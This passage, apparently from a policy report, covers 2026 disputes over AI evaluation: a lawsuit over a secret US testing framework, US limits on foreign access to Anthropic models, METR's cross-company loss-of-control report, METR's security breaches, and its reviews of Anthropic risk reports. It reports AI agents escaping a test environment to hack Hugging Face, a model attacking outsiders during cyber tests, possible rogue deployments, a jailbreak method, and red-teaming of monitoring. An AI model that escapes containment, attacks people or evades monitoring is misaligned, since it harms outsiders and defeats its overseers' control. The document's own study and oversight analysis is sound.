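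The complaint also compares the government with independent evaluators. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published their own investigation, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work. Protect Democracy argued that evaluators trying to prevent a repeat could not know whether the government's framework tested for this kind of failure. The comparison is fair on speed and detail, though METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI had invited them.

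The Office of Science and Technology Policy responded quickly to the lawsuit, releasing 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages confirmed little beyond the involvement of Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead counsel, told him she expected an agreement soon on a schedule for releasing records.

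On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court, in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the text of the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The government replied on 30 October and, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, refused to produce key documents despite the September agreement. If the agreement settled only the scope and timing of the reply, as El-Mallawany had described it in advance, the agencies kept the right to claim exemptions.

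The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. It had to supply a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small site that tracks AI disputes, describes the contents of the index.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
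|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and is the hardest of the four to reconcile with what officials had said before. In August the White House official described the framework as unclassified. In October the government's lawyers claimed that its release could be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. Perhaps the official was mistaken, or perhaps someone classified the document later. US classification rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only under the direction of a senior official. If the framework was already classified when officials went through it with companies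 in August, everyone who saw the classified text should have had a security clearance.

Exemption 3 applies where another law forbids disclosure. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with officials about threats and defences. That law does not obviously cover a framework the government wrote itself. Exemption 5 protects privileged internal documents, such as drafts and legal advice. Courts have long held that agencies can't use it to hide rules they have adopted and are applying, and the framework appears to be such a rule. The government could answer that the framework is voluntary and so isn't a rule, or rely on the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents.

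Protect Democracy therefore has good arguments on Exemptions 3 and 5, but it must also defeat Exemption 1, because one valid exemption is enough to withhold a document. Judges seldom overrule the government on classification, but they can read a disputed document in private and order the release of any parts that are not secret. This document is seven pages long, so reading it would take little time. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

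The government's claim for withholding the trusted partners' names is stronger. According to the government, the names come from confidential customer lists that companies gave to the National Cyber Director, and Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. A company could reasonably object to showing its rivals which customers it had chosen for early access. The public also has an interest in the names, because early access is valuable and officials could use it to reward political allies, though there is no public evidence that they have.

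Campaigners can make some use of the index, which confirms that a seven-page framework existed one day before the deadline. It also shows that officials were writing to labs about trusted partners from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. The government pointed only to the draft executive order for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. That draft includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If the search was thorough, the four bodies have no final document that explains the legal basis. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

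NIST is not one of the four bodies, and the request did not cover test results, so the lawsuit will not decide whether the public can see CAISI's unpublished reports. A campaigner could ask NIST separately for the June order. The government could not easily withhold it as a draft or as advice, because it is already in force. Requests to the NSA would be much less likely to succeed, because a 1959 law lets the agency withhold almost anything about its activities. As testing moves from CAISI to the NSA, freedom of information requests will reveal less about it.

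### CAISI's leadership, name and reporting line

CAISI had little leadership of its own to resist the order. Collin Burns directed it for four days in April and published no findings in that time. He had worked at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration over military use of its models. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that officials forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic.

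His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Neither he nor the government gave a reason at the time, so his resignation cannot be taken as a protest against the pause. It left CAISI without a permanent director while the departments were finishing the framework. According to the Wallstreetcn article, CAISI was also missing from the agencies named as part of GOLD EAGLE and had played no central role in the dispute over Anthropic's models.

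The most recent detailed account of the centre, an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. This is the centre's third name in three years, and each change has brought the name closer to the language of the government of the day. The centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was acting director.

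Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that the article does not name. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim therefore has less support than the halt in publication, which anyone can check on NIST's website.

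An informal reporting line would be harder to challenge than a formal one, because a formal transfer would normally leave a document that Congress could question and campaigners could request. Informal requests can be made by phone, and a finding could change before it reached a written draft. Freedom of information law also excludes White House offices whose only job is to advise the president, though it covers the Office of the National Cyber Director. Campaigners could still request the centre's own copies of emails, subject to the usual exemptions.

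Critics quoted in the report fear that officials will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more influence and money to the centre, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both could happen at once, with a better-funded centre running more tests for officials while the public learned less about them. Neither side can point to a finding that the White House has changed, and outsiders cannot detect such a change while the centre publishes nothing.

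Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the centre's responsibilities, including its voluntary agreements with developers, are not set out in law, and that more money alone might not give it the authority to do its job. Congress could define those responsibilities in law and require the centre to publish its findings, with exceptions for classified material. Officials would then have to state a legal ground for withholding a report, and a general pause like the one in June would require a vote in Congress.

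## The US government's limits on foreign access to new models in 2026

While the administration was moving model testing away from CAISI, it also limited who outside the United States could use new American models. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a legal order that led the company to take two models offline worldwide. In September it informally asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them.

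### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had launched the two models only days earlier, with Fable 5 as the version of Mythos 5 meant for the general public. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* identifies the directive as a letter from Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Export controls usually restrict the sale of sensitive goods, such as advanced chips, to particular countries, but this order depended on the user's nationality. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

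Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It obeyed the order but warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases.

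The government gave Anthropic its evidence only verbally, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that another company apparently tipped off the officials. It also describes a possible political motive. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration's allies denied any connection.

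The British government asked for an exemption. According to Ingham's *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (2026), Downing Street officials contacted people across the US administration, but Washington worried about the security risks of letting the technology leave the country. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026).

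The government lifted the controls on 1 July, according to a University of Surrey press release. Fable 5 became available to the public again. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5 went only to selected US organisations, and only after a government review.

### Whether the June order reached foreign testers

The order's wording covered UK AISI's British staff, since they were foreign nationals. In the weeks before the launch, the institute had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards alongside the US government and several private organisations, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. There is no mention of an exemption for testers in Anthropic's statement, and Britain's request for a national exemption had failed. The institute therefore almost certainly lost access to both models, though the dates its access stopped and restarted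 are not public.

The AI Security Institute had regained access by 25 July at the latest, when Mythos 5 began attacking outsiders during the institute's cyber tests. The institute was using a version that was not for sale to anyone (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

The order covered only two models from one company. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol while the order was in force, and UK AISI also had early access to that model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House had requested a limited preview of GPT-5.6. The request concerned customer access, and outside testing went ahead.

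UK AISI lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a dispute between the Commerce Department and Anthropic over a jailbreak. UK AISI had not found the jailbreak and was not involved in the dispute. A better agreement with Anthropic would not have helped, because a company cannot promise access that US export law forbids.

### The September request

By August the White House was influencing who could use new models without an export order. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

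Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a set of US organisations. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not submitted the model to UK AISI before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute had tested Mythos 5, which was under a similar customer limit, so the limit on Mythos 5.1 does not explain the decision. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, which it released the same week. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review advanced models.

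The likely explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) says the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that the reason was that "they're American companies" and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

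The official's account of the policy is doubtful, because Anthropic worked with the US government and UK AISI at the same time in the weeks before Fable 5's launch in June. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or it had previously allowed both governments to test at once. The tests of Astra fit the official's account better, because US agencies may have finished with that model first.

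It is less clear what Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September, two days before the report. Kelly linked the request to all three models, under a headline that the companies "could" withhold new models and a subheading that Anthropic had already declined to submit a second one. Neither company answered Kelly's questions before publication. Anthropic also declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg. Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only model that the evidence clearly shows a company withholding. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

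The British government said little in public. After the Mythos 5.1 story, the Cabinet Office said that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", but did not address its lack of access to the model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access. The government lobbied in private, as it had in June, and this time it succeeded.

### The October reversal

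On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request. The change followed lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister, and covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

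Developers are therefore allowed to share models with the institute again, but it is unclear whether they have. No entry on the institute's publication list up to 26 October describes a pre-release test carried out after the reversal. This is only weak evidence that sharing has not resumed, because two weeks is a short time to test a model and publish the results, and the institute publishes only a minority of its tests.

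The September measure was a request, though some reports call it a ban or an order, and outsiders have fewer ways to challenge a request. The June directive had a legal basis that critics could challenge, and its recipient described it publicly within hours. SC Magazine UK reports that Legion, a legal AI start-up, began court proceedings on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. The September request became public only through unnamed sources, and the companies were formally free to refuse it, so a court would have had little to review. A campaigner in Britain could ask the institute's department for its correspondence about Mythos 5.1. Officials would probably cite the exemption for relations with other states, but they would first have to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

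### Independent evaluators with foreign staff

A rule like the June order restricts independent evaluators as well as governments because it applies to individuals. Apollo Research is based in London, so the order would have barred its British staff from the two models. Apollo's conversion to a public benefit corporation, an American type of company, would not have changed this. METR is an American nonprofit, but the order would also have covered any foreign researcher working in its US office. US export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The law normally exempts permanent residents, but the order, as Anthropic described it, referred to all foreign nationals, so it is unclear whether permanent residents were exempt.

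Developers would have to enforce such a rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality. A developer with such checks could keep access open to an evaluator's American staff and exclude their foreign colleagues. METR might manage with a smaller team, but Apollo would have far fewer people to choose from, and a foreign government institute might have nobody. In June, Anthropic had no such checks and disabled the models for every customer, so even an all-American evaluator would have lost access.

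The September request was narrower. It reportedly named UK AISI and did not mention private evaluators. OpenAI chose Apollo as one of its four embedded assessors in November, after the reversal, so being based in London did not exclude an evaluator by then. But the official reason for the request, that US systems should be secure before partners get the models, would apply equally to a private company in London. The published accounts describe nothing that would have prevented the White House from extending the request to Apollo.

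METR, an American nonprofit, lists its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 under 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model, and marks it as a partnership with the company. Anthropic thus gave at least one outside evaluator access before release, even though the White House wanted a US review first and was trying to keep new models from an allied government's testers.

The contrast between METR and UK AISI does not show that independent evaluators in general have more secure access than government institutes. METR is both private and American, and the official's explanation suggests that nationality was the reason. A better comparison would be with Apollo's access to the same model. The date of METR's access also does not show whether US agencies had already finished their own tests, or whether Anthropic asked officials before giving METR access. If UK AISI did receive Opus 5.5, the contrast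 does not exist.

### The case for a national first look

A model that finds flaws in widely used software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them. If US agencies are the first to learn that a new model can break into a control system that hundreds of power companies use, they can arrange the repair before more people learn what the model can do. The US government also has legal authority over the developers, and would take much of the blame if one of their models disabled a hospital network. If Britain had its own leading AI company, the British government would probably want to see that company's models first too.

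The July incident at UK AISI, when staff took three days to notice that models were attacking real people, slightly strengthens the case for admitting testers by nationality. But an outside partner of Anthropic's made a comparable mistake, so the incident is a better argument for strict containment rules for all testers.

The main objection to having the US test first is that it can leave other countries no time to test before release. If a developer finishes a model on 1 September and plans to launch it on 1 October, and US agencies use all 30 days that the June executive order allows them, UK AISI gets the model on launch day, along with everyone else, unless the developer delays the launch.

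Keeping foreign testers out also adds little security when the developer is about to sell the model to the public. UK AISI usually tests through an API, so the model stays on the developer's computers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, excluding British testers does nothing to reduce that larger risk. The argument for a US first look is stronger for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations.

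Excluding UK AISI also leaves the public with less information. CAISI had stopped publishing its reviews, so UK AISI was the main government source of findings on new American models. If only US agencies test a model before release, and they publish nothing, the public must rely on the developer and any independent evaluators it gives access to.

Other governments face the same problem. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but did not get Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The article also quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, who wrote that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal makes his claim look too strong, but UK AISI regained its access by persuading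 the White House, which supports part of his case.

Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would address the cause of both episodes better than another memorandum with a developer, since a government caused the interruption each time. But a White House guarantee could be as easy to withdraw as the September request was. Joint testing might last longer, because it would give US officials something in return. UK AISI and CAISI tested o1 together in 2024. If they did the same with new American models, US officials would see the results as early as anyone and British testers would not have to wait.

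## METR's risk report on four companies

When METR assessed one company at a time, that company could usually block the result. In early 2026 METR assessed four together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine models they were using internally, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on 19 May. The report covers loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and the developers cannot stop them. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which helped METR negotiate the agreements, says the report is more than 300 pages long and calls it the first independent assessment of that risk across the industry.

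### How METR made the report

METR's *Progress Report*, from autumn 2025, sets out a plan to assess each developer as a whole company, instead of one model at a time, and then combine the assessments into a public account of the industry. Companies use their strongest models internally first, often months before the public gets them, as *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter, points out. A test timed for the launch therefore comes after the company has already been using the model. METR instead assessed what each company was running between 16 February and 16 March 2026, whether or not a launch was near.

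Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions misbehaviour that companies reported privately, details of their monitoring systems, and facts about the models' architecture. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An outsider who only sent the models questions could not have learned most of this. Anthropic separately let a METR researcher work inside the company to attack its monitoring.

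METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could remove details or make them anonymous. METR wrote the public report only after this step. It sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a courtesy and not for approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

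METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it able to withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR said the depth of its access let it put this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

METR published the report nine weeks after the assessment period ended, a long delay given that it expected the risk to grow substantially within months. Some delay was unavoidable because METR had to write more than 300 pages, but four rounds of negotiation over private evidence probably added to it.

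### What a reader can conclude from the redaction statement

At the top of the report, METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For example, if METR judged a company's monitoring adequate based on five pieces of evidence and the company redacted one, METR could leave this statement unchanged as long as the other four still supported the judgement. It would have to tell readers about the redaction if the missing piece was the one that had persuaded it.

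A reader can therefore take the published evidence as roughly what METR relied on. However, METR acknowledges that the companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark these cuts in the text. METR alone decided which cuts mattered, and it calls this a subjective judgement.

The statement also covers only METR's conclusions about risk. A redaction that didn't affect those conclusions could still matter a great deal to someone with another question, such as a union asking how many jobs the agents had replaced. Incidents that a company never reported to METR would not show up as redactions at all.

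METR's later work gives some reason to trust the statement. In August, METR and Redwood Research used nearly the same wording for their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead stated at the outset that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's clean statement about one report is more believable because it disclosed such a problem in another.

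The May statement is also more useful than METR's earlier comments on redaction, because in it METR told readers how much secrecy affected its own findings, which they need to know before quoting them. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage in October 2025, it endorsed the company's reasons for secrecy, judging the redactions justified on balance.

### Why one company could hardly suppress it

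The pilot agreements were unusual in giving the companies no right to approve the public report. OpenAI, for example, could not block the four-company report in May, but five weeks later METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The companies' lack of a veto mattered more because the report covered four of them. A company that dislikes a report about itself alone can withdraw its cooperation, which may leave little to publish. If one of the four had withdrawn, METR would still have had evidence from the other three, its own tests of public models, and the companies' system cards. It could have supported most of a conclusion about the industry, and the company that withdrew would have lost its chance to correct that conclusion.

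The order of events also favoured METR, because each company had to approve individual facts for disclosure before it could see how METR used them in the draft. After reading the draft, a company could still complain or refuse to take part next time.

A joint report also gives each company less reason to resist, because a headline about rogue AI agents does a company less harm when it covers four companies instead of one. But a joint report makes it harder for the public to hold any one company responsible.

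These protections depend on several companies taking part. With four participants, METR could attribute a fact to "one developer" without revealing which one. If three had withdrawn, readers would have known that every anonymous detail described the fourth, which could then have bargained much as it would over a report about it alone.

### Where the report still depended on consent

The four companies took part voluntarily, and METR let them withdraw without public disclosure at any point before they approved non-public information for the report. If a fifth company had joined, seen an unflattering private report and left, METR would not have disclosed it. METR's website names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, and xAI among those that have given it access to models, but neither is in the report. METR may never have invited them, and nothing suggests that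 either joined and left, but outsiders could not tell if one had.

Letting companies leave without public disclosure weakened the main pressure to stay in a joint project, which is the embarrassment of being known to have left. METR may have had no choice, since companies might not otherwise have joined a first attempt. Leaving unnoticed should be harder in a second report of the same kind, because the four participants' names are now public and readers would notice if one were missing.

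METR is open about how much it needs the companies' goodwill. It had "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One commenter on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true of any single company, which is a good reason for an evaluator to work with more than one.

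Money is a smaller problem. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it relies on those companies for free model credits. Its donors include UK AISI, a government institute.

The campaign group Secure AI Now uses the report to argue that Congress should require what METR "had to ask for". It says legislation could close gaps such as participants' ability to leave silently, the redaction rights and the small number of participants. It attributes these gaps to voluntary cooperation rather than to METR's design. This is mostly right, but METR's reluctance to compare companies was its own decision, and a law that only guaranteed access would not change it.

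The newsletter also quotes statements that the companies let METR publish under their names, such as one from Google that its staff use AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code". A legislator could question Google about that statement in a hearing, but could not use the report to rank the four companies' safeguards. Anthropic gave METR the most access, letting a researcher in to attack its monitoring, and got the worst publicity as a result. The sharpest criticism of a named company's monitoring that Secure AI Now found was about Anthropic's.

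### METR's substitute for security clearance

METR's agreements gave it commercially valuable secrets from four competing companies. It cannot take part in the classified tests that US agencies run, and it has no government to vet its staff or prosecute them for leaks. It has built a private version of these safeguards, which it described in February 2026.

METR's six confidentiality levels serve the same purpose as Secret and Top Secret markings. They range from public information to material restricted to a few people inside METR, and they cover funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as models. Staff put the level at the start of document and chat channel names, so nobody has to remember what is sensitive.

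METR also uses information barriers to limit cleared staff to what they need to know, as governments do. It restricts who can see an unreleased model's output, and it has the researchers on each evaluation make a secret copy of the evaluation's software that colleagues cannot open. The researchers refer to the model by its animal codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab" instead of the company's name.

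New METR employees have a one-to-one training session in which a colleague asks them awkward questions. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room, and betting on public prediction markets about subjects where an employee may have inside knowledge.

METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common standard in the software industry. It means that an auditor found METR's controls suitably designed on a given date. The more demanding Type II tests whether controls work over a period of months.

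The main thing METR lacks is an outside investigator. Officials who vet people for higher security clearances can examine their finances, foreign contacts and criminal records, and they repeat these checks every few years. METR does its background checks during hiring. A METR employee who leaks would probably lose the job and might face a lawsuit, whereas a cleared official who reveals classified information can go to prison. Stealing trade secrets is a crime in the US, but a careless remark to a journalist usually is not.

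### What the rules cost a public watchdog

METR's policy forbids staff from using non-public information when they comment on AI developers. Staff may point out that a company's safety framework lacks something METR recommends, or that one model did better than another in METR's published tests. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model that can do a particular task, because even a true one could reveal what METR has seen.

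Suppose a chief executive tells a Senate committee that no AI system can yet break into a bank unaided, but a METR researcher saw that company's unreleased model do it a week earlier. The researcher would not be allowed to contradict the executive, and METR could do so officially only if its agreement with the company permitted it. A UK AISI official in the same position would also have to stay silent in public, but could tell a minister the same day. METR has no one in government with whom it can routinely share a company's secrets.

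The rules therefore do little harm when METR can wait for a report and negotiate over its contents, but much more when the public needs a warning quickly. The extracts METR has published from its policy do not mention an emergency procedure, and a watchdog that expects to see the most dangerous models first ought to have one.

METR's silence about a company is also hard to interpret, because METR refuses to confirm or deny access. This refusal protects developers' launch plans, but it lets a company turn METR away without worrying that METR will tell reporters.

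Without such rules, METR would not have seen the four companies' models. But the rules are better suited to publishing careful reports than to raising alarms, so campaigners who need an alarm raised will have to rely on someone who has less access but can speak more freely.

### The two security incidents of 2026

On 31 August METR (2026) disclosed that outsiders had attacked its systems twice that spring. The first attack, in March, began when an intruder obtained an API key, a secret code that lets software use a company's AI models and charges the use to an account. A METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal rented server, through a web application written largely by AI. A flaw in the application switched off its login check without warning, leaving it open to anyone on the internet for several days. The intruder found it, probably by searching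 newly registered web addresses, and asked one of the agents for its key.

The intruder used the key for three weeks and consumed credits with a commercial value of about $600,000. The developer, which METR does not name, had supplied the credits for free, so METR did not lose that money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The key gave access only to models that the public could already use.

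METR took so long to notice because its evaluations normally use huge volumes of text, it received no bill, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. About $200,000 a week of free usage did not stand out, which suggests that METR, though it refuses developers' money, benefits a good deal from the free usage they provide.

The second attack came in early May, while METR was finishing the four-company report. METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get hold of frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to probe METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff fraudulent messages. METR turned off nearly all its public services and cut its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

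During the same period, METR also had a security flaw in one of its own services. Its public website for reading test records accepted database queries, and a bug allowed an outsider to reach unpublished results. METR had meant the database to hold only material on non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones by mistake. METR took the service down during the first response to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

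The hackers had briefly tried this service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken anything. METR considers it highly unlikely that they reached the sensitive records, because they would have had to exploit the bug, find the right files and download them without causing a single error message. METR based this judgement on its own investigation with its security consultants, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

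The information barriers worked in March because the researcher whose server was compromised had no sensitive information to lose. They failed in May because data was on the wrong side of a barrier, where only luck could protect it. The March breach could have been far worse if the stolen key had given access to a model with its safeguards off. The model would have stayed on the developer's computers, so the intruder would not have obtained a copy, but criminals could have used it for three weeks before anyone noticed.

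METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public websites to a separate system, required a security review before researchers put applications online, and added spending alerts where it can. It showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publication and changed some minor wording at their request.

### Whether governments keep secrets better

METR's security incidents give some support to the argument that developers should trust only governments with unreleased models. Governments can vet staff thoroughly, jail people who leak and keep the most sensitive work on networks with no connection to the internet. UK AISI can also draw on the NCSC, which tracks who is attacking British institutions, whereas METR depended on a tip-off. The attackers METR faced seemed to want money, and a hostile state's intelligence service would have been much harder to keep out.

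But the argument assumes that people and agencies with these advantages keep secrets, and they often have not. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to be the NSA's, and one of them was soon used in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI's parent agency. In March 2025 senior US officials discussed imminent air strikes in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and included a journalist by mistake. Like these officials, the METR researcher had worked outside the employer's own systems, but the researcher had nothing sensitive there.

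A clearance is evidence that someone is unlikely to betray a secret deliberately. METR's two incidents came from a faulty application, an overlooked bug and data in the wrong place, not from disloyalty. Vetted employees can make the same mistakes. UK AISI's staff had passed civil service checks, but in July they still took three days to notice that models were attacking outsiders from the institute's own test system.

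Comparing METR's security with governments' by counting incidents would be unfair, because governments hold far more secrets and attract far better attackers, and nobody publishes the number of failed attacks. The known cases do support a distinction between kinds of secret. Only a government is suited to handle nuclear weapons data, which belongs on isolated networks. Most pre-release testing involves no classified information, and testers reach the model over an ordinary connection to the developer's computers. For that work, a tester's everyday security matters more than its legal status, and the developer can inspect that security before granting access.

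Governments also have more power to hide their failures. In 2022 someone at the British Ministry of Defence mistakenly sent out the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. After the ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, the government obtained a court order that stopped the press from reporting the leak, or the order itself, until July 2025. METR was slow to disclose the stolen key, taking five months when UK AISI took a week to report its July incident. But a private evaluator could not count on a court to keep a breach out of the news for almost two years.

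## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's security mattered more after 15 October 2026, when Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and access to its internal tools. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR. Evaluators had usually tested a nearly finished model through an API. Inside the two companies they could also examine training records, monitoring systems and models that might never be released, so a candid report could harm the companies more.

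### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

By then METR had spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company describes how its models could cause a catastrophe and argues that the risk is low. METR lists five of these reviews between 28 October 2025 and 5 November 2026. For the first, on sabotage by Claude models, METR drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For the second, in March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic revised the text while METR was assessing it.

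METR's sharpest review came on 8 May 2026 and covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development, where the danger is that an AI system could do research without people and, for example, speed up AI progress beyond anyone's control. Anthropic judged this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It argued that AI research, the field it knows best, gives early warning for other fields, and that Opus 4.6 was not close to taking over the work of its entry-level researchers.

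Ordinary tests could not support that claim because the model already scored near the maximum on most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the survey's faults, the worst of which was the choice of answers. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

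Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them to ask for clarification, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them. It also noted that people may give more reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was 15 employees below 50% and one unknown.

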